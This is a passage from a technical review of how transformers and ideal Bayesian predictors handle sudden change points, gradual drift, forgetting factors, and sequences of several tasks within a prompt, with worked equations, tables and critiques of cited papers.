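Each run either grows by one or ends. The weights, scaled to add up to one, are the probabilities of the run lengths, and the next prediction is the average of the predictions for each run length, weighted by those probabilities. On measurements from drilling a well, the inferred run length dropped to zero where the data visibly jumped, and the predicted uncertainty widened just afterwards, when few relevant measurements were available.

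The algorithm can ignore everything before the last change because Adams and MacKay assume that the new rule is independent of the old one. If an old rule can come back, or if the new rule resembles the old one, data from before the change is still evidence, so the ideal predictor has to use it.

Every observation also adds another run length to track. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable ones. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) considers the case of at most one change and instead merges neighbouring candidate change times that imply similar rules after the change. In the paper's tests, merging candidates gave a more accurate estimate of when the change happened than dropping them did. A cruder approach is to discount old data by a fixed forgetting factor at each step. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) analyses a form of linear attention that can learn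 such a discount.

### Transformers that trained on unchanging sequences

A transformer has no reason to do any of this averaging if no training sequence ever changed partway through.

Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran almost exactly the coin experiment above in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences that each used one coin throughout, with a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They tested it on 4,096 sequences in which the probability of a one was 0.2 for the first 128 tokens and 0.8 after that. At token 256, with 128 tokens from each coin, the model's excess loss was 0.276 bits per token, compared with 0.280 for the ideal predictor that assumes no change. Both still gave roughly even odds. When the switch came after 64 tokens, the excess loss at token 256 was 0.08 bits for both.

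A second transformer was trained only on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Like the earlier predictor for the 90% and 10% coins, the ideal predictor for this training data recovers only once the tokens after the switch outnumber those before it. With the switch at token 128, the ideal predictor's excess at token 256 was 0.57 bits and the transformer's was 0.60. Between those two tokens, the transformer was up to 0.17 bits better than the ideal predictor. This is possible because the ideal predictor is optimal only for the training distribution, which doesn't include sequences with a switch.

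Feder and Urbanke found the same slowness with 64-symbol sources, in which each token has two independent parts, each with its own table of transition probabilities. In one test they replaced both tables after 256 tokens. At token 1,024 the model's excess was still 0.416 bits per token, compared with 0.066 on a source that had not changed. On the changed source, the ideal predictor for the unchanging training sequences had almost the same excess, 0.417 bits. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reports similar interference from earlier examples in small regression transformers trained on prompts that each contained a single task.

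The relevant baseline for a changing prompt is the ideal predictor for sequences that change. A model trained without such changes has had no chance to learn to match that predictor.

### Networks that trained on changing coins

Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 binary tokens. They divided each sequence into segments and generated each segment with a separate coin, whose bias they drew from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. The networks received only the tokens, with no markers for the segment boundaries.

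Two of their rules for placing the switches have an exact ideal predictor. The first rule comes from *Partition Tree Weighting* (PTW), a data-compression method by Veness, White and colleagues (2012). A fair coin toss decides whether the sequence splits at its midpoint. If it does, each half gets its own toss, and so on down to single tokens. Half of all sequences never change, but a 256-token sequence has four switches on average.

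The PTW predictor averages over all the divisions this procedure can produce. There are 458,330 of them for just 32 tokens, but because the choice is the same at every level, the number of steps needed to update the average grows only with the logarithm of the length. The predictor's losses depend heavily on where a switch falls. Among 256 tokens, a single switch at the midpoint has a prior probability of 1/8, so not knowing about it adds at most 3 bits to the loss. To place a boundary after token 100, the procedure has to cut the sequence into seven pieces. This division can add as many as 13 bits to the loss, and the predictor must also learn the coin afresh in each piece.

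The second rule, LIN, allows a switch at any point. A segment that has lasted $r$ tokens ends with probability $1/(2r)$, so the longer a coin has been in use, the less likely it is to change at the next step. The exact predictor for LIN averages over every possible way of dividing the sequence into segments, and its running time grows with the square of the sequence length. Genewein and colleagues also placed switches at regular intervals and, in a fourth condition, drew segment lengths uniformly from 1 to 256.

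They measured regret, the total excess loss over a predictor that is given the true bias at every step. No real predictor can reduce regret to zero, so they added a second reference, an oracle that learns each coin's bias from the data but restarts its count at the true boundaries. The gap between this oracle and the ideal predictor is the unavoidable extra loss from hidden boundaries. Any further loss beyond the ideal predictor's is due to the network.

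Most networks predicted almost as well as the ideal predictor on the kind of data they had trained on. Genewein and colleagues tested transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks (RNNs), plus versions of the two recurrent types with an added memory stack. They trained each from ten random starting points and evaluated it on 10,000 new sequences. With the best starting point, every architecture came close to the ideal on PTW data, the simple RNN slightly less so. On LIN data, every network matched the ideal almost exactly from every starting point. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned the interval and did as well as the oracle.

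For uniformly drawn segment lengths, there was no exact ideal predictor to compare with. Networks trained on such data did better than the LIN predictor, a strong general method that isn't optimal here. A network that beats a reference hasn't necessarily beaten the best possible predictor, because the reference may have been built for another distribution.

### Other switching patterns and longer sequences

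Next, Genewein and colleagues kept the coins and changed the rule for placing switches. Networks trained on LIN data and tested on uniformly drawn segment lengths did about as well as the exact LIN predictor. Networks trained on PTW data did slightly better than the exact PTW predictor, but this advantage tended to be smaller for networks that had fitted the PTW rule more closely. Those networks had also learned the rule's bias toward switches at midpoints, which made their predictions worse when switches fell elsewhere.

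The networks were trained on sequences of 256 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 4,096. Regret relative to PTW rose with length for every architecture. LSTMs, with or without a stack, did best on the longer sequences, and the simple RNN with a stack did worst. In an example with 512 flips of a coin with a fixed bias, the transformer's predictions became noticeably worse from about token 256, where its training sequences had ended, while the recurrent networks' predictions stayed fairly stable.

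Part of this deterioration comes from the position of the switches rather than from length itself. The PTW rule puts its most likely switch at the midpoint, so lengthening a sequence from 256 to 512 tokens moves that switch from token 128 to token 256. In the unchanging-coin example, the LSTM lost most around tokens 128 and 384, as if a switch were still most likely halfway through each stretch of 256. Genewein and colleagues checked this by training some networks at 32 tokens and others at each test length. The networks trained at 32 did worse than the others at both shorter and longer lengths. A similar test on a longer prompt should keep the typical distance between changes the same, or the result will mix the effect of length with the effect of moving the switches.

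The comparison also covers only predictions. Feder and Urbanke point out about their own results that matching losses do not show that a network computes the probabilities of the competing hypotheses.

### A transformer built by hand

For regression prompts, Dudley and colleagues wrote out how a transformer could carry out the ideal computation. Each prompt consists of pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, with Gaussian noise in the labels and independent linear rules before and after the change. For each candidate change point $k$, the best estimate of the current rule comes from ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on the pairs after $k$. The ideal prediction averages the results:

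$$\hat y_t=\sum_k \alpha_k\,m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the prediction under candidate $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is the probability of that candidate given the pairs so far.

The construction has four layers. In the first, an attention head gives equal weight to all pairs so far, which yields a running average of $x_ix_i^\top$, $x_iy_i$ and $y_i^2$. The layer's feed-forward part multiplies this average by the position number to get a running sum, $P_j$, at each position $j$.

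In the second layer, the model looks up the running sum at each candidate change point and subtracts it from the latest one,

$$S_k=P_{t-1}-P_k.$$

The terms up to $k$ cancel, so the difference $S_k$ covers exactly the pairs after $k$. Ridge regression needs only these sums, not the individual pairs. The last two layers work only at the position of the new input. They turn each $S_k$ into a prediction, compute how probable each candidate is, and form the weighted average. Feed-forward layers that are wide enough can approximate all of these steps to any desired accuracy.

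The number of attention heads grows with the number of positions where the change might fall, because each head returns only one blend of earlier positions. To keep the running sums at positions 10 and 11 separate, the model needs two heads. If the change may fall anywhere from position 10 to 20, the construction uses eleven heads for the candidate positions and one for the latest sum. If the position is known, one head is enough. If nothing is known about the position, a prompt of a thousand pairs would need about a thousand heads.

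This shows what is sufficient, but a transformer may need less. The best transformers in the coin experiments had 16 layers with eight heads each, and they came close to the ideal on sequences with 255 possible switch positions. Neighbouring candidate switch positions also lead to nearly the same prediction, so Yang and colleagues can merge them with little loss. A transformer might do something similar.

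The published proof has a gap that is easy to repair. The probability of candidate $k$ depends on how well it explains the whole prompt, both before and after the change. Dudley and colleagues score only the part after the change and state that the earlier part cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. It doesn't cancel, because the earlier part covers different pairs for each $k$. In the coin example, a change after flip 59 leaves one flip to explain, which has probability 1/2. A change after flip 50 leaves ten, and their particular sequence has probability 1/495. If only these flips counted, the wrong candidate, flip 59, would win by a factor of about 250. But the second layer has already retrieved $P_k$, which holds the sums needed for the missing term, so the last layers can include that term and the theorem's conclusion stands.

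The theorem also leaves open whether training would ever find such weights, so Dudley and colleagues trained transformers to see.

### Trained transformers on regression and moving systems

In the regression test, each prompt had 30 pairs. During training the change point was equally likely to be any position from 10 to 20, and in the test it was always 12. Dudley and colleagues compared models that received different information about the change through their position signals. One model got none, another got the range of possible positions, a third got the exact position from the start, and a fourth got it only once the change had happened. They averaged the squared error at each position over 5,000 test prompts.

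At the change, the model with advance notice returned to roughly the error it would have with no examples, which is the best possible result because the prompt did not yet contain anything about the new rule. The other models kept applying the old rule, and their errors rose to almost ten times that level. One pair later, the model that now received the position of the change had caught up with the one that had it from the start. The remaining two needed several more pairs. They behaved alike because the model given no information had already learned from its training prompts that changes come between 10 and 20.

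Advance notice also helped before the change. From position 10 onwards, the other models had to account for the chance that the rule had already changed, so their predictions were slightly worse while the old rule still held.

Dudley and colleagues then compared each model with the best possible predictor for the information it was given. The model given the exact position of the change closely matched ridge regression on the current segment, and the model given the range closely followed the average over candidates. Both results support the view that training produces something equivalent to the construction.

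In another version of the test, the new rule was roughly the opposite of the old one, $w_2=-w_1$ plus a small random term. The old examples still reveal most of the new rule, so the ideal predictor estimates $w_1$ from them, reverses its sign, and corrects the result as new examples arrive. A transformer trained on such prompts, with the position of the change supplied, closely matched this ideal too. Models can evidently learn how successive rules are related, which the construction does not cover because it assumes the rules are independent.

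The second set of prompts came from linear dynamical systems. Each prompt was a trajectory of 40 states, in which a fixed matrix, plus noise, produced each state from the one before. A different matrix took over at a position between 15 and 25 in training and at position 17 in the test. This task is harder than regression because the inputs are not independent and a model has to estimate a whole matrix from a few transitions. The results were much the same. The transformer given no information about the change point took several steps to recover, but it closely followed the ideal predictor that averages over possible change points. The transformer given the exact position matched the ideal predictor that restarts at that position.

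### Forecasts with the date of the change supplied

Dudley and colleagues also tested a pretrained forecasting model on real data without retraining it. They took records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021 and extracted episodes of 30 time steps around known policy changes. The model received several complete episodes as examples, followed by the beginning of a new one, and forecast the next three steps. In some versions, it also received each time step's distance from the policy change.

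With this date information, the average absolute error was about 25% lower, but only for forecasts made shortly before the change, which extended past it. The advantage faded once the model had data from after the change, because that data reflected the new pattern. The input to every version, including the one without the date, also indicated whether the policy was likely to push cases up or down. The 25% is therefore the benefit of learning the date when the direction is already available, and a forecaster who has neither might see a different gain.

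In a similar test, they forecast the next day's US federal funds rate and S&P 500 index, with or without the distance to the nearest interest-rate announcement as an input. The error on both series was lowest with the plain distance and highest without it.

These results are useful to forecasters, who often know such dates in advance. They are weaker evidence about prompts with unannounced changes. In the disease data, the date helped most before there was anything to detect, and neither test compared the model with an ideal predictor, which nobody can compute for real epidemics and markets.

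### Conditions the experiments did not cover

Dudley and colleagues ran synthetic tests with only one change between two linear rules. They acknowledge that their theory has both limits, but suggest that these may matter little in practice because the disease and financial data contained several shifts and were not linear. The models were given the dates of those shifts, so the forecasts are not evidence that a transformer would find several unannounced changes by itself. Genewein and colleagues tested several hidden changes in one sequence, but only with coin flips, where the model has to learn just one number for each new segment.

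The test is also limited because it placed changes only at positions within the training ranges. Position 12 was fixed in the test but fell within the training range of 10 to 20, and position 17 fell within the range of 15 to 25. A model can do well there without being able to detect a change at position 5 or 25. The ideal predictor for the regression training data would itself fail on a change at 25, because by then it would have ruled out any further change. It would also do worse than necessary on a prompt whose rule never changed. After position 20 it would be certain that the rule had switched, so it would ignore the first ten pairs even though they were still good examples.

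## Test gradual drift and how much of the past to keep

After a sudden change, a predictor can in principle find the change point and discard everything before it. Under gradual drift, it instead has to discount old examples at a suitable rate.

### A mean that keeps moving

Suppose a hidden mean $m_t$ takes an independent random step of variance $q=0.01$ at each position, and a predictor sees it only through noise of variance 1:

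$$m_t=m_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad y_t=m_t+v_t.$$

If the mean stayed still, the average of $n$ observations would have a squared error of $1/n$, which goes to zero. When the mean drifts, the step $e_j$ comes after $j-1$ of the observations, and all of those miss it. The gap between the current mean and the plain average is therefore

$$m_n-\bar y_n=\frac1n\sum_{j=2}^{n}(j-1)\,e_j-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j.$$

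All the terms are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\mathbb{E}(m_n-\bar y_n)^2=\frac1n+q\,\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n}\approx\frac1n+\frac{qn}{3}.$$

For a long prompt this grows as about $0.01n/3$.

If the steps and the noise are Gaussian, the best tracker is the Kalman filter, which updates its estimate and its uncertainty with every observation. Let $p$ be its error variance just after an observation. The next step of the mean raises the variance to $p+q$, and combining that with a new observation of variance 1 lowers it to $(p+q)/(p+q+1)$. The error settles where the two effects balance:

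$$p=\frac{p+q}{p+q+1}\;\Rightarrow\;p^2+qp-q=0\;\Rightarrow\;p=\frac{-q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}\approx0.095.$$

| Observations | Still mean, plain average | Drifting mean, plain average | Drifting mean, best tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.129 | 0.127 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.338 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.33 | 0.095 |

Drift therefore changes the limit, and no predictor can get below 0.095 in the long run. The plain average does almost as well as the best tracker over the first ten observations, so a test on short prompts could not distinguish them.

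In a test that scores predictions of the next observation, the lowest possible squared error is about 1.105, compared with 1 for someone who knows the mean. A tester who hasn't calculated this floor might blame the model for the difference.

### How fast to forget

Once its error has settled, the Kalman filter follows a simple rule:

$$\hat m_t=\lambda\,\hat m_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,y_t,\qquad\lambda=1-p\approx0.905.$$

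The number $\lambda$ is a forgetting factor. Here each observation loses about 9.5% of its weight at every step, and half of it in seven steps. For any other $\lambda$ below 1, the error in a long prompt is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}+\frac{q\lambda^2}{1-\lambda^2}.$$

The first term is observation noise that the average has not smoothed out, and the second is error from stale observations. The total is 0.129 with $\lambda=0.8$ and 0.50 with $\lambda=0.99$. A plain average of the last 17 observations gives 0.111, so the length of the memory matters much more than exactly how it fades.

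The right factor depends on how fast the drift is. If a predictor keeps $\lambda=0.905$ while the step variance falls to 0.0001, its error is 0.050, although 0.010 is possible. If the variance rises to 1, its error is 4.6, although 0.62 is possible. A test should therefore include drift both slower and faster than in training.

The direction of the drift also matters. If translations move steadily from formal French towards slang, the average step isn't zero, and the estimate lags behind. With $\lambda=0.905$, the lag is about 9.5 steps. If the mean rises by 0.1 at every step, this lag brings the squared error to about 0.95, ten times the floor for random steps of the same typical size. A predictor that also estimated the trend could remove most of that error, but a forgetting factor alone can't.

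### Linear attention with a forgetting factor

Qin and colleagues put drift of this kind into the regression prompts used in most of the theory. Each label still comes from a linear rule, $y_i=\langle w_i,x_i\rangle$, but the rule now changes at every example:

$$w_i=\gamma w_{i-1}+e_i.$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much of the old rule remains after each step. The inputs, the starting rule and the random steps are Gaussian, and the labels have no noise.

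Their model is one layer of linear attention whose running sum shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each example. With $\lambda=1$ it is ordinary linear attention. The main theorem assumes $\gamma<1$, infinitely many training prompts and a special starting point for the weights. Under gradient flow, training then converges to a global minimum of the loss, and the trained model predicts

$$\hat y_{n+1}=D_1\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda^{\,n+1-i}\,y_i\,x_i^\top\Big)\tilde\Lambda^{-1}x_{n+1}.$$

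The constant $D_1$ and the matrix $\tilde\Lambda$ depend on $\lambda$, $\gamma$, the variances and the prompt length. The formula is a weighted version of the one-step learner derived in the same analysis for fixed rules.

Old examples are worth keeping even though the labels are noiseless, because each pair gives information about the rule only along the direction of its input. In ten dimensions the model has to combine many pairs to estimate the whole rule, and the randomness of the inputs acts like noise in the sum. Forgetting faster increases that noise, while forgetting more slowly gives more weight to pairs from outdated rules.

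For long prompts with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the formulas reduce to something easy to work with. Let $V=\sigma_e^2/(1-\gamma^2)$ be the long-run variance of each component of the rule, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of a step. The error in $d$ dimensions is then

$$dV\left[1-\frac{\gamma^2(1-\lambda^2)}{(1-\lambda\gamma)(d+2-d\lambda\gamma)}\right].$$

At $\lambda=1$ the fraction is zero, so ordinary linear attention eventually does no better than always predicting zero. When the number of dimensions is very large, noise from the inputs dominates, and the best weight for each pair is proportional to the correlation between its rule and the current one. That correlation is $\gamma^k$ after $k$ steps, so the best choice is $\lambda=\gamma$. In ten dimensions the best $\lambda$ is slightly lower. Qin and colleagues caution that $\lambda=\gamma$ need not be optimal in general.

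### Comparison with adaptive filters

The experiments used 10 dimensions, 100 examples per prompt, a step variance of 0.01 and ten million training prompts. As predicted, the training error was lowest at some $\lambda$ below 1. The choice of $\lambda$ also mattered on test prompts of 10, 50 and 100 examples. Training converged even from random weights, which suggests the special starting point is only a convenience for the proof.

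Qin and colleagues report lower errors for the attention layer than for two classic adaptive filters. Least mean squares (LMS) corrects its estimate a little after each error, and recursive least squares (RLS) refits the past data with a forgetting factor. The table shows their results for the filters, along with the errors of always predicting zero and of the attention layer at its best $\lambda$, both calculated from the formula above.

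| $\gamma$ | Always predict zero | LMS | RLS | Attention layer | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.925 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.975 | 2.03 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The filters are a weak baseline because in several rows they barely improve on predicting zero. Each used the same setting for every $\gamma$, a step size of 0.01 for LMS and a forgetting factor of 0.98 for RLS. Both settings imply a memory of 50 examples or more, but at $\gamma=0.8$ the rule's correlation with its earlier value halves in about three examples. The paper notes that the best filter setting depends on $\gamma$, so a fair comparison would also tune the filters to $\gamma$.

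The Kalman filter that knows $\gamma$ and the step variance is a better reference, because it is the best possible predictor here. At $\gamma=0.95$, its long-run error is at most $d\sigma_e^2/(1-\gamma^2(1-1/d))\approx0.53$. The attention layer's error of 0.67 is much lower than the error with no forgetting, but at least a quarter above the best achievable error.

Deeper models did better in both training and testing. Qin and colleagues suggest that stacked layers track changes on several timescales. A simpler explanation is that each layer adds another gradient step, which brings the prediction closer to the least-squares fit. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and the paper doesn't provide a theory of deeper models.

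### A changing rule under a fixed law

With $\gamma$ below 1, the rule changes at every example, but the law that generates it soon stops changing. At $\gamma=0.95$, the variance of each component of the rule starts at 1 and settles near 0.10 after about fifty examples. From then on the prompt is stationary, like the machine that swaps its coins at a constant rate. The theorem therefore covers a rule that changes under a fixed law, but not a prompt whose drift speeds up or one that keeps moving away from where it began.

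The appendix extends the convergence result to $\gamma=1$, where the rule drifts without limit, as in the tracking example. But convergence of training doesn't guarantee a bounded error. The single gradient step never adjusts for the particular inputs in the prompt, so its error scales with the size of the rule. In ten dimensions with $\lambda=0.95$, the covariances in the appendix imply an error of at least about 22% of the labels' variance, which keeps growing. A Kalman filter's error would level off on the same prompts, so a floor in the tracking problem doesn't guarantee that a given model will have one.

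In the theorem, the forgetting factor $\lambda$ is a single number fixed before training, although the abstract calls the mechanism a "learnable recency bias". Gradient flow finds the best weights for that $\lambda$. The theorem doesn't show that a network would learn the right rate of forgetting, or that it would change the rate when a prompt drifts faster.

The language experiments don't fill this gap. Qin and colleagues replaced the softmax attention in a small GPT-2 with linear attention, either with or without forgetting, and fine-tuned both versions on prompts of labelled examples. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), with 20 examples per training prompt. The other was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), with 10 per prompt. The version with forgetting was more accurate and more confident on both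 tasks, and $\lambda=0.9$ gave the best results on the reviews.

They attribute the gain to the non-stationarity of real data. But neither task contains deliberate drift, and what makes a review positive doesn't change from one example to the next. If the factor acts at every token, as it does in the recurrence, a token 66 positions back keeps only a thousandth of its weight within a layer. The gain may then come from focusing better on the text being classified. A more direct test would change the labelling rule slowly through the prompt and compare the result with that for the same examples in shuffled order.

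### Gates that depend on the content

Most practical forms of gated linear attention calculate the forgetting factor, or gate, from each incoming token. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, showed that one such layer can carry out a gradient step with a separate weight on each example. In the simplest case, the weight on example $i$ is the product of all the later gates:

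$$\omega_i=g_{i+1}\,g_{i+2}\cdots g_{n+1}.$$

If every gate equals $\lambda$, the layer applies a fixed forgetting factor. A single gate near zero removes nearly everything before it, much as the ideal predictor does once a change point is certain. The same layer can therefore handle steady drift and sudden changes if its gates respond to the right evidence.

Li and colleagues studied prompts whose examples come from tasks related to the final task to different degrees. Under mild conditions, only one set of weights is best, apart from an overall scale. A gated layer can reach it only if its gates can produce those weights from the tokens. If all the gates lie between 0 and 1, for instance, an older example can never get more weight than a newer one.

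A layer can also have the tracking calculation built in. *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attention step with a Kalman filter. The trained layers kept information evenly on a memorization task and attended to a few important positions on a selective copying task. The best rate of forgetting therefore depends on the task. Keeping everything can also cause interference in long sequences. *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* points out that the memory in gated linear attention has a fixed capacity, so stored items interfere with each other as the sequence grows.

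### What softmax attention can do instead

Ordinary softmax attention has no running sum to shrink. As *Random Feature Attention* (2021) explains, it doesn't model distance explicitly and relies on positional encodings, the signals that tell the network where each token stands. One such method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score of a token in proportion to its distance. If a token $k$ positions back has content score $s_k$ and the penalty is $a$ per position, its weight before scaling is

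$$e^{s_k-ak}=e^{s_k}\,(e^{-a})^k.$$

The penalty thus acts as a forgetting factor of $e^{-a}$. With $a=0.1$ this is 0.905, the best value in the tracking example. If the content scores are all equal, the weights, once scaled to add up to one, give the same weighted average as the settled Kalman filter. One attention head could therefore track the drifting mean in a long prompt as well as any method can, if its penalty suits the speed of the drift.

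In *Dynamical Kernel Attention*, Racioppo (2026) derives the penalty from a model of what the tokens measure. Each token is a noisy reading of a hidden state that tends to return to an equilibrium, as in Qin's rule when $\gamma<1$. After a long gap, a reading no longer helps predict the current state, and the best prediction is the equilibrium. The size of the penalty follows from the state's decay rate, so the preference for recent text isn't arbitrary.

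Racioppo also points out that because softmax attention weights must add up to one, a head moves its weight back to distant tokens when no recent token is relevant. His version adds an empty slot that can absorb this weight, so the head can leave its estimate nearly unchanged. It predicted text better than ALiBi far beyond the training length, but that experiment didn't test how well it tracks a known drift.

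Some work directly supports the idea that softmax attention can do tracking. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) constructs an attention block that takes recent observations and its own earlier estimates. When the block uses only the latest observation and estimate, it matches the Kalman filter exactly. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (Akram and Vikalo, 2024) trains transformers on many randomly drawn dynamical systems, so that the models could not just memorize one of them. The paper's constructions and experiments support the view that a transformer can perform Kalman filtering in context.

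Whether an ordinary model discounts older examples on a given prompt depends on its training. Jiang, Qin and Zhu (2025) studied radio channels that change over time in *In-Context Learning for Non-Stationary MIMO Equalization*, and they suspect that standard softmax attention makes rapid variation harder to follow. The check is to alter one example at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. If the prompt drifts steadily, the effect should shrink with the example's distance from the query, at about the rate set by the best forgetting factor. Researchers have also fitted such discount rates to pretrained language models.

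### Regret when the best choice keeps changing

In reinforcement learning, forgetting too slowly leads to bad choices as well as bad predictions. The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. If the rewards change over time, the natural measure is dynamic regret, the total gap between the best available reward in each round and the reward the learner expects to get:

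$$\mathfrak{R}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for transformers trained to imitate a good algorithm. Let $J$ be one more than the number of changes, and let $\Delta$ add up the sizes of the changes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

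$$\min\left\{\sqrt{JT},\ \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\right\}.$$

This matches the best known rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss per round vanishes. If the rewards drift by up to 0.01 in every round, then $\Delta=0.01T$ and the bound is about $0.2T$ before constants and logarithms. The loss per round can therefore stay constant for as long as the drift continues, which is the bandit version of an error floor. The bound guarantees that this loss vanishes only if changes become rarer or smaller relative to the length of the run.

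The algorithm imitated in the proof keeps several windows of different lengths and restarts when a test detects a change, rather than using a fixed forgetting factor, so $J$ and $\Delta$ don't need to be known in advance. Chen and colleagues show that a transformer can approximate both operations.

The result assumes that the imitated algorithm performs well while changes are small and that a transformer can reproduce the algorithm's action probabilities. The corollary that gives the bound also needs at least $CT^3\log T$ training runs, for some constant $C$, and an approximation error of at most $T^{-3}$. For 1,000 rounds, that means several billion runs multiplied by $C$. The construction's feed-forward width grows as $T\log T$ divided by the approximation error, so it would need roughly $10^{13}$ units. This is far wider than any real network, although Chen and colleagues argue that modern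 language models readily reach the required scale.

The proof also replaces the softmax with a ReLU and duplicates the inputs for convenience, though the paper discusses an extension to standard transformers.

In the experiments, a 16-layer GPT-2 matched and sometimes beat two standard bandit algorithms, with or without the restart mechanism. One environment multiplied the rewards by a cosine wave. The model trained on waves with periods between 50 and 200 rounds, and the test periods were about 56 and 40. A model trained on such waves can predict a reversal that a general algorithm has to detect, so this training may explain part of its success. The other environment raised rewards in two blocks of rounds. As described, the rise didn't favour any particular action, so the best action may never have changed.

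### Old evidence in a changing environment

The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) bases forgetting on whether evidence in the context is still valid, meaning that using it now leads to better decisions than ignoring it. Age alone doesn't determine validity, so a forgetting factor, which discounts older evidence, works well for steady drift but poorly when earlier conditions recur.

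According to the survey, it has been established theoretically that transformers can represent learning and policy-improvement procedures in context, and dynamic regret provides a standard of comparison when the best policy changes. Some benchmarks also follow an agent before, during and after a change, though reporting practices vary. There is not yet a theory of a limited context in which some of the evidence is wrong. Run and Ding propose splitting regret into the parts caused by the changes themselves, by poorly chosen context and by an imperfect model. They present this split as a target for future work, not a theorem. They also list deliberate poisoning of the context with outdated material as an open problem.

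Their proposed test for stale evidence is useful even without a theory. The tester presents the same decision with four contexts: none, current evidence only, current evidence plus strong examples from before the change, and the full history cut off at the change. The policy's weights stay fixed, and the contexts being compared should match in length and format. If adding the old examples lowers performance, they are misleading the model. The tester can also lengthen the old history while keeping the amount of new evidence constant. If the model then takes longer to recover, this indicates that it is keeping too much of the past.

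Gradual drift has no single cutoff, so the tester can vary how many recent examples the model sees. In the tracking example, the best tracker's error falls as the history grows and then stays at 0.095. If a model's error falls and then rises, the model is giving old examples too much weight. If the error levels off early and well above 0.095, this suggests that the model forgets too fast, although a model that can't combine the examples properly would produce the same curve.

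## Test several tasks placed one after another in a prompt

When a prompt switches once to an unrelated rule, a model can ignore everything before the switch without doing worse. But when a prompt goes from translation to arithmetic and back, the earlier translation examples become useful again. Researchers call learning from such a prompt in-context continual learning, after the older problem of training one network on several tasks in turn. In that kind of training, learning a new task tends to overwrite what the network learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

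### A layer that averages every task

Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, worked out the error for a very simple model. Their prompt joins $T$ regression tasks. Task $t$ has its own weight vector $w_t$ and supplies $M$ examples with noiseless labels $y=\langle w_t,x\rangle$, followed by a query. The model is one layer of linear attention with a mask, so each prediction uses only what came earlier. It uses the weights that *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* derived for prompts with a single task.

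At the query of task $t$, the layer predicts

$$\hat y_t=x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{t(M+1)}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{s,i}\,x_{s,i}.$$

This is nearly the single-task formula, but the sum now runs over all the tasks so far and gives every example the same weight.

The expected squared error has three parts. The irreducible part is the error of the best linear predictor, which is zero here. With uncorrelated inputs of unit variance in $d$ dimensions and long training prompts, the other two are

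$$\underbrace{\frac{M}{(M+1)^2}\cdot\frac{d+1}{t}\cdot\frac{\|w_1\|^2+\dots+\|w_t\|^2}{t}}_{\text{variance}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Big\|\frac{M}{M+1}\cdot\frac{w_1+\dots+w_t}{t}-w_t\Big\|^2}_{\text{bias}}.$$

The variance comes from having few examples and goes to zero as $M$ grows. The bias approaches the squared distance between the average task and the current one.

Take two tasks whose weight vectors have length one and are orthogonal. With many examples, the layer's estimate at the second task approaches $(w_1+w_2)/2$, so the bias approaches

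$$\Big\|\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}-w_2\Big\|^2=\frac14\|w_1-w_2\|^2=0.5.$$

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, so the layer gets only halfway to a correct answer. The table gives the errors in ten dimensions.

| Examples per task | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Bias on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

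With ten examples per task, the two errors are almost equal, so a tester who stopped there would see hardly any interference. Retraining the layer on two-task prompts would not help, because it could only rescale the sum, and no other scale does better for orthogonal tasks.

### Forgetting as reweighting

To measure forgetting, Li, Ding and Hu ask the query from task $t$ again at the end of the prompt and compare the new prediction with the first one. The examples of task $t$ are still in the prompt and in the sum, but their share has fallen from about $1/t$ to about $1/T$. The paper therefore describes forgetting as a reweighting of tasks, not a loss of information.

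With five orthogonal unit tasks and many examples, the error on task 1 rises from 0 to 0.8 by the end of the prompt, while the error on task 4 rises from 0.75 to 0.8 and the error on task 5 stays at 0.8. Early tasks show the most forgetting only because the layer's error on them was lower to begin with. The final error is the same on all five, and reordering the tasks would not change the layer's final answers.

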